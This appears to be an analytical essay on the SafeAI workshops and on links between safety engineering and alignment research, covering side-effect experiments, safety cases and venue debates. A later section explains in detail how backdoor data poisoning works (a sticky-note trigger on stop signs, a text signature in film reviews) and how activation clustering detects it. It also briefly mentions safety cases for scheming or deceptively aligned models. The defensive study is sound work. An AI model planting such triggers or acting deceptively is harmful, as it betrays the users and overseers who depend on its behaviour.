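Side effects were a promising subject for both communities, since they matter for a farm drone as well as for a superintelligent system. The non-profit Partnership on AI describes them in *SafeLife* as a problem with short-term and long-term implications. SafeLife itself is a simulated world for testing whether agents cause side effects. A poster listed in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2020* (2020) introduced it. At the next edition, *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh,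 2021) used SafeLife to examine whether agents become safer as they become more capable.

In SafeLife, an agent moves around a grid of living and dead cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game where patterns grow or die depending on their neighbours. The agent's task was to build patterns in marked places and then go to an exit. The grid also contained green patterns that were not part of the task and did not affect the reward. Burden and colleagues measured side effects by comparing the green cells with how they would have been without the agent. A score of 0 means the agent left them undisturbed, and a score of 1 means it destroyed them all.

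They trained agents with two common algorithms, DQN and PPO, and tested each version on 13,000 episodes.

| Agent | Training steps | Tasks passed | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5 million | 4% | 0.23 |
| DQN | 30 million | 30% | 0.25 |
| PPO | 5 million | 68% | 0.32 |
| PPO | 30 million | 71% | 0.24 |
| Random actions | none | 10% | 0.69 |

More training made DQN much better at the task but no safer. Side effects were generally worst in episodes where an agent earned between 20% and 80% of the possible reward, perhaps because it had only partly mastered those tasks. Burden and colleagues therefore suggested using an agent's confidence to decide when it should be more cautious. *How Sure to Be Safe?* describes a later test of this idea in SafeLife and another simulated world, with a safety policy that took over when confidence fell below a threshold. This approach improved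 the trade-offs the agents could achieve.

This is close to the York group's monitors, which also trigger a response when a measurement leaves its expected range. Both groups used a farm drone as an example. But Burden and colleagues cited no safety-engineering research, although two of the three were SafeAI organisers and had unusually good access to the engineers.

Judging by their titles, a few other papers combined ideas from the two fields. In 2022 Ann-Katrin Reuel and others used stress testing to find situations in which an autonomous system would face an ethical dilemma. In 2023 Felippe Schmoeller Roza, Karsten Roscher and others contributed two papers on assuring the safety of reinforcement-learning agents that estimate their own uncertainty. However, no paper from 2021 or 2023 was obviously co-written by a safety engineer and an alignment researcher. SafeAI got the two groups to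 attend the same meeting and sometimes to criticise the same papers, but there is little sign that they did research together.

### Is AI safety already a kind of safety engineering?

The gap between safety engineers and alignment researchers matters less if alignment research is a branch of safety engineering. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) come close to this view in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, which ended on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 after two rounds of screening.

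They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers in data, followed by lack of monitoring and badly specified systems. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which included agents that resist correction and the few papers on existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared work on noisy data with reliability engineering, and work on controlling agents with control theory. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of technological safety, and that people should not equate it with preventing extinction. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh added that a narrow focus on extreme risks sidelines the engineers who are already fixing today's systems.

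The review shows that a lot of AI safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but it is weaker evidence that the field is an extension of engineering. Searching for "robust" was bound to find many robustness papers. The databases also leave out most preprints and all of the online forums where alignment researchers publish much of their work, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. They excluded papers specific to one application, which probably removed much of safety engineering. They also compared the subjects of papers, which doesn't show whether the researchers worked together. People can write about noisy data without having read any reliability engineering, just as the papers at SafeAI could share a subject without sharing references.

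*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against this kind of view, although its target is an earlier paper by Weidinger and others. Defining the field as a branch of engineering would exclude the many projects that try to prevent harm from AI without using recognisable engineering methods. This is a good objection to the definition, but it is less of a problem for Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's practical proposal to let more kinds of researchers in.

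### Assurance cases for the most capable AI models

A year after the last SafeAI, alignment researchers began to adopt one of the engineers' main tools, the safety case. In *Safety Cases* (March 2024), Clymer and colleagues proposed that developers of advanced AI should write them too. They rated 16 example arguments that a developer could use on practicality, strength and whether they would still work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

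AISI made safety cases a research programme in the same year. It took its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard and planned detailed "sketches" of safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed. It admitted that nobody could yet write a complete one. Its partners included two leading AI developers and the safety groups Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and it was also talking to system safety researchers. By then Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included some form of safety case in their plans for highly capable models. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) later applied the idea to debate, a proposed method of supervising AI in which models argue with each other before a judge. SafeAI 2020 had included a York paper on assurance arguments and a poster on AI debate, but as separate contributions.

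The York group approached the same models from the engineering side. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument that considers the whole system around an AI model. According to the University of York's *The BIG Argument*, this includes systems that use frontier and general-purpose models. McDermid, a co-author, said in the university's announcement that the argument brings together the group's existing methods, including AMLAS.

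No source credits SafeAI with any of this, but some of the same people were involved. Three of the transfer assurance paper's four authors also co-wrote *The BIG Argument*. David Lindner, first author on the impact regularisers paper, co-wrote a 2024 paper on safety cases for AI systems that might scheme against their developers. These researchers could have learned about each other's fields in many other ways, and the York group was working on safety cases before SafeAI existed.

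Feakins and colleagues, who include Ibrahim Habli of the York group, think that alignment researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. They mainly object that the new safety cases concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release. Aircraft are safe, they argue, because engineers reduce the chance of harm throughout development, not just because planes don't crash in tests. They also found technical mistakes. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence is sufficient. Clymer and colleagues had also suggested that reviewers consider a "risk case" alongside the safety case, an idea that the British defence ministry had already examined and rejected.

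The complaint about release decisions applies more to Clymer and colleagues than to AISI, whose definition covers training as well as deployment and which wanted evidence about how AI companies are organised. Feakins and colleagues also concede that engineering methods do not transfer easily. Engineers normally judge a risk by its probability and severity, but the severity of human extinction seems to be infinite. Feakins and colleagues propose the British principle of making risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows a company to stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This may not help, since hardly any cost is grossly disproportionate to preventing extinction.

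As an alternative, they sketched a safety case that covers two dangers, help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. For each, the argument covers development, release and later monitoring, and is written in a notation that engineers already use for military aircraft. SafeAI's organisers had hoped for this sort of combined work, but seven years after the first workshop, Feakins and colleagues were still calling for stronger collaboration between assurance specialists and experts on frontier AI.

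## How much influence did SafeAI have, and did being a workshop limit it?

The clearest sign of SafeAI's influence is its best paper of 2019, on hidden backdoors in neural networks, which other researchers have cited hundreds of times. But the paper went online two months before the workshop, so it is hard to say how much SafeAI contributed to its success. Most of the evidence about the series has the same problem, partly because workshop papers usually appear elsewhere too.

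### Criticisms of workshops as venues

In October 2025 arXiv, the server where many computer scientists post papers before or instead of publishing them formally, announced that it would only take review articles and position papers in computer science if a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Acceptance at a workshop would not be enough, because workshop review "generally does not meet the same standard of rigor of traditional peer review", according to arXiv's explanation as quoted by a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion forum where dw64 (2025) posted the notice. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that arXiv was reacting to a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated, which had burdened its volunteer moderators.

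The 2025 policy for arXiv's computer science section came more than two years after the last SafeAI, and it doesn't affect ordinary research papers. But SafeAI also took position papers, which were two to four pages long in 2020 and four to six in 2022. Under the policy, SafeAI's review alone would not be enough for the section to accept one of these.

As early as 2022, the moderator of arXiv's section on computation and language explained in *Moderating principles* that a two- or three-page sketch of an idea, without results, does not qualify as a scholarly article, even if a workshop or conference has published it. This was one moderator's policy for one section, and it left room for more detailed proposals.

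SafeAI's procedures give some support to the complaint about rigour. The organisers accepted 62% of submissions in the years with a known count, and authors had little time to act on the reviews. In 2022, they had nine days between the decision and the deadline for the final version, which is enough to revise some text but rarely enough to run a new experiment.

The circle of people involved was also small. In their 2023 preface, Pedroza and colleagues thank 53 programme committee members, at least five of whom had co-written a paper or poster in that year's programme, as had Pedroza. Two of the 2019 organisers, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, had co-written one of that year's five candidates for the best paper award, according to CSER. None of this shows that anybody judged their own work, but review was single-blind, so reviewers could see when they were judging a colleague.

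Workshop papers also tend to count for less than conference papers when researchers apply for jobs. SafeAI's organisers knew that the workshop was some authors' second choice. In the call for papers for SafeAI 2020, they welcomed papers that the main AAAI conference had rejected and invited authors to include AAAI's reviews. They were also planning a special issue of a journal, which could have given authors a more prestigious publication.

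A workshop's reputation is also fragile. SafeAI relied on volunteers and needed AAAI's approval every year. It lapsed after five editions, so it had little time to become a name that hiring committees would recognise.

### Arguments for workshops

One reply is that light review suits the work that belongs at a workshop. *Comment 220*, written for a 2022 panel at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, suggests that conferences could reject empirical papers outright if they lack statistical tests, an analysis of errors or code that reproduces every result. Researchers who want feedback on more preliminary work could submit it to a workshop instead. This arrangement would suit SafeAI's position papers and talk proposals, though it means accepting that a workshop paper is weaker evidence than a conference paper.

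The commenter who quoted arXiv's notice on Hacker News disagreed with it entirely, arguing that reviews are now usually much better at specialised workshops because experts in a niche organise them. The commenter gave no data and only pointed out that conferences and journals have published fraudulent work. Still, the argument is plausible for a workshop on a single technique, where almost any reviewer can judge almost any paper. It fits SafeAI less well, since a specialist in train control may have little to say about a paper on reward functions. However, the organisers recruited a broad committee, which must have made it easier to find suitable reviewers. In 2023 it included people from Airbus, BMW and NASA as well as university researchers on alignment.

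SafeAI published papers quickly, but researchers could publish even faster by posting preprints. The first SafeAI proceedings appeared online on 20 January 2019, a week before the meeting. Papers for the 2020 edition were due on 20 November 2019, with decisions on 8 December. *DPatch* (Liu et al., 2018), which described an attack on object-detection software, appeared as a preprint in June 2018, nearly eight months before the first SafeAI meeting.

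They could still benefit from the discussion. SafeAI put the DPatch paper in the same session as the paper on backdoors and one on what attacks on machine learning mean for accountability, so people presenting technical work had to debate with people interested in who is to blame when a system fails. Few main-track conference sessions would combine these subjects. It is harder to tell whether such debates improved the papers. Liu et al. posted a new version of the DPatch preprint in April 2019, three months after the workshop, but the file is the same size as the previous version, so they probably changed little.

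### An archive "similar to arxiv"

SafeAI's organisers tried to offer permanent publication with the freedom of a preprint. In their calls for the 2020 and 2022 workshops, they promised that papers on CEUR-WS would be permanent and described the series as "similar to arxiv". The licence let anyone reuse a paper with credit, and authors could leave theirs out of the proceedings.

The comparison with arXiv is fair on access and copyright, but it understates the workshop's reviewing. According to *Moderating principles*, arXiv moderators check that a submission is a scholarly article on the right subject, not whether it is novel or correct. SafeAI had at least two people review each paper. The organisers presumably wanted to reassure authors that they could still submit the same work to a larger conference, but they couldn't guarantee this because each conference or journal makes its own rules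 about earlier publication. An editor might well treat a reviewed paper in a numbered proceedings volume differently from a preprint.

Opting out of the proceedings solved that problem for authors but made the workshop's influence harder to trace. If a paper was discussed at SafeAI, left out of the proceedings and then published at a larger conference, its citations would go to the conference version, and later readers might never learn that SafeAI had played a part.

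### The best paper of 2019

The winning paper did stay in the proceedings. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) wanted to protect companies that train neural networks on data they cannot fully trust, such as images labelled by crowdworkers. Seven of the eight authors worked at IBM Research.

In their main example, an attacker takes pictures of stop signs, adds an image of a sticky note to each, labels them as speed limit signs and slips them into the training data. The network learns to classify ordinary signs correctly, so it passes the usual tests. But when it sees a stop sign with a sticky note, it classifies it as a speed limit. The note is the trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only the attacker knows about. More formally, a backdoor works if

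F_P(f_T(i)) = t, while F_P(j) = F(j)

Here F is a network trained on clean data and F_P is the network trained on the poisoned data. The function f_T adds the trigger to an input i from the class under attack (a stop sign), t is the label the attacker wants (speed limit), and j is any input without the trigger.

Chen and colleagues' idea was that the poisoned network gives the same label to real speed limit signs and altered stop signs, but for different reasons. It recognises the first by the features of a speed limit sign, and the second by the features of a stop sign together with a sticky note. This difference should be visible inside the network. Their method has five steps:

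1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, the numbers from which the network computes its answer.
3. Group these records by label, so that everything labelled as a speed limit is together.
4. Compress each record to a small set of numbers, because distances between points become less informative when there are too many dimensions.
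5. Divide each group into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres (here k = 2).

K-means splits the data into two clusters even when nobody has tampered with it, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The simplest test is to compare their sizes. Clean data tends to split roughly in half, but if 150 of 1,000 images labeled as speed limit signs are altered stop signs, the clusters should contain about 850 and 150 images. Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Chen and colleagues suggested treating a class as suspicious if it scored above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

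The third test takes longer, because the defender removes the suspicious cluster, trains a new network without it and uses that network to classify the removed images. If the network classifies 140 of the 150 images as stop signs and ten as speed limits, their original label, the ratio of images given the original label to images given the most common other label is 10/140, or about 0.07. By default, a cluster with a ratio below 1 counts as poisoned. A person can confirm the result by looking at an average of the cluster's images, which in this case would show a stop sign with a note on it.

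Chen and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. They poisoned the review data by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them as negative. In their experiments, k-means put the poisoned examples in a different cluster from the legitimate ones more than 99% of the time. To their knowledge, this was the first method that could find such examples and repair the network without a trusted dataset. One earlier set of defences for handwritten digits needed between 10,000 and 60,000 verified images.

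Comparing cluster sizes works only if the attacker has poisoned a minority of the examples with a given label. Subtle triggers are also a problem for this type of defence. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean examples do not separate well when the trigger is, for example, a single pixel in a small photograph.

### Citations and use

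*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* has 741 citations on the bibliographic site AMiner, which does not date its count. This is a lot for any paper, and shows that good work published at a workshop can still be widely cited. IBM included the method in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, its free collection of tools for attacking and defending machine-learning systems. TrojanVision, a separate library, has its own version, and its developers credit the method to Bryant Chen "in SafeAI@AAAI 2019" on the documentation page *training_filtering*. IBM obtained a patent on activation clustering in November 2021, according to Patent Leaderboard's page on one of the inventors, *Wilka Carvalho*.

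Most of this would probably have happened without SafeAI. The preprint, dated 12 November 2018, already mentions the release in IBM's toolbox. The workshop version by Chen and colleagues opens with the same abstract, so people could cite either version for the same result, and we can't tell from a combined citation count how many found it through the workshop. SafeAI did provide an award, an audience and a formal reference. The bibliography dblp lists the paper under the workshop's name, and TrojanVision's credit line suggests that at least some users associate the method with SafeAI.

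A prize-winning paper is also a poor guide to the other 54 full papers from the years with a known count. A fairer test would be to count citations for all 12 full papers of 2019, combining the preprint, workshop and later versions of each. This would still favour some subjects. Backdoors were a new and popular topic in 2019, and people who propose a new attack or defence normally cite the earlier ones. Safety engineers write partly for practitioners, who may use a paper without publishing anything that cites it.

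For example, Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, listed what developers should consider when deciding how to validate a self-driving vehicle. The list covers the conditions the vehicle is meant to operate in, the objects and events it has to detect, its manoeuvres and how it handles faults. They expected the list to be incomplete and offered it as a starting point for a public master list. A test engineer could use it to spot a missing test without ever citing the paper. A standard, a regulator's guidance or a company's test plan that refers to the paper would be stronger evidence of influence on practice. The toolbox and the patent show that people turned SafeAI research into products, but not that the research changed the rules for safety-critical systems.

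### Assessments of the workshop

CSER's claim that the workshops "embed safety in the wider field" is an organiser's view of its own event. CSER published it on 31 January 2019, four days after the first edition, when it was too early to know what SafeAI would achieve, so it is better read as the organisers' hope for the workshops.

Two years later, Dean and colleagues observed that safety workshops had become a regular part of the large AI conferences. This provides some outside support, but they were describing a general trend and did not try to measure SafeAI's contribution to it. The survey of backdoor attacks and TrojanVision's documentation are also independent, but they discuss a single paper's method, not the workshop.

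There is better evidence that SafeAI kept a small community together. Nine of the 53 people on the 2023 programme committee had given a talk or co-written a paper at the first edition. They included Francesca Rossi of IBM, who gave a keynote in 2019, and Nathalie Baracaldo, a co-author of the backdoor paper. At least three papers and posters in 2023 still dealt with backdoors or poisoned training data. But researchers were writing about these attacks in many other places by then, so the workshop may simply have followed the field.

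### Did SafeAI lead to AAAI's safety tracks?

AAAI already ran a special track on safe and robust AI at its 2023 conference, where the last SafeAI took place, and the alignment track followed two years later. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the alignment track's three co-chairs for 2026, had co-written the SafeAI 2023 paper on attacking reinforcement-learning agents. The workshops may have made safety a more familiar subject at AAAI and helped the conference's organisers see it as a field of its own.

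The link with Hadfield-Menell is weak evidence for this. He was already well known for his alignment research, which is reason enough to ask him to chair a track on alignment. None of the three co-chairs had organised SafeAI. Their call for papers doesn't mention the workshop, and justifies the track by the need to keep increasingly capable AI systems aligned with human values.

SafeAI is also an unlikely cause because its submissions had levelled off at between 44 and 48 a year. AAAI would hardly have created a track for many times as many papers on that basis. The surge of interest in language models after ChatGPT's release is a more likely explanation for the alignment track, but it cannot explain the 2023 track, which AAAI had already planned by then. If the alignment track had grown out of SafeAI, its chairs would probably have included one of the workshop's organisers, or at least kept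 certification on the list of topics.
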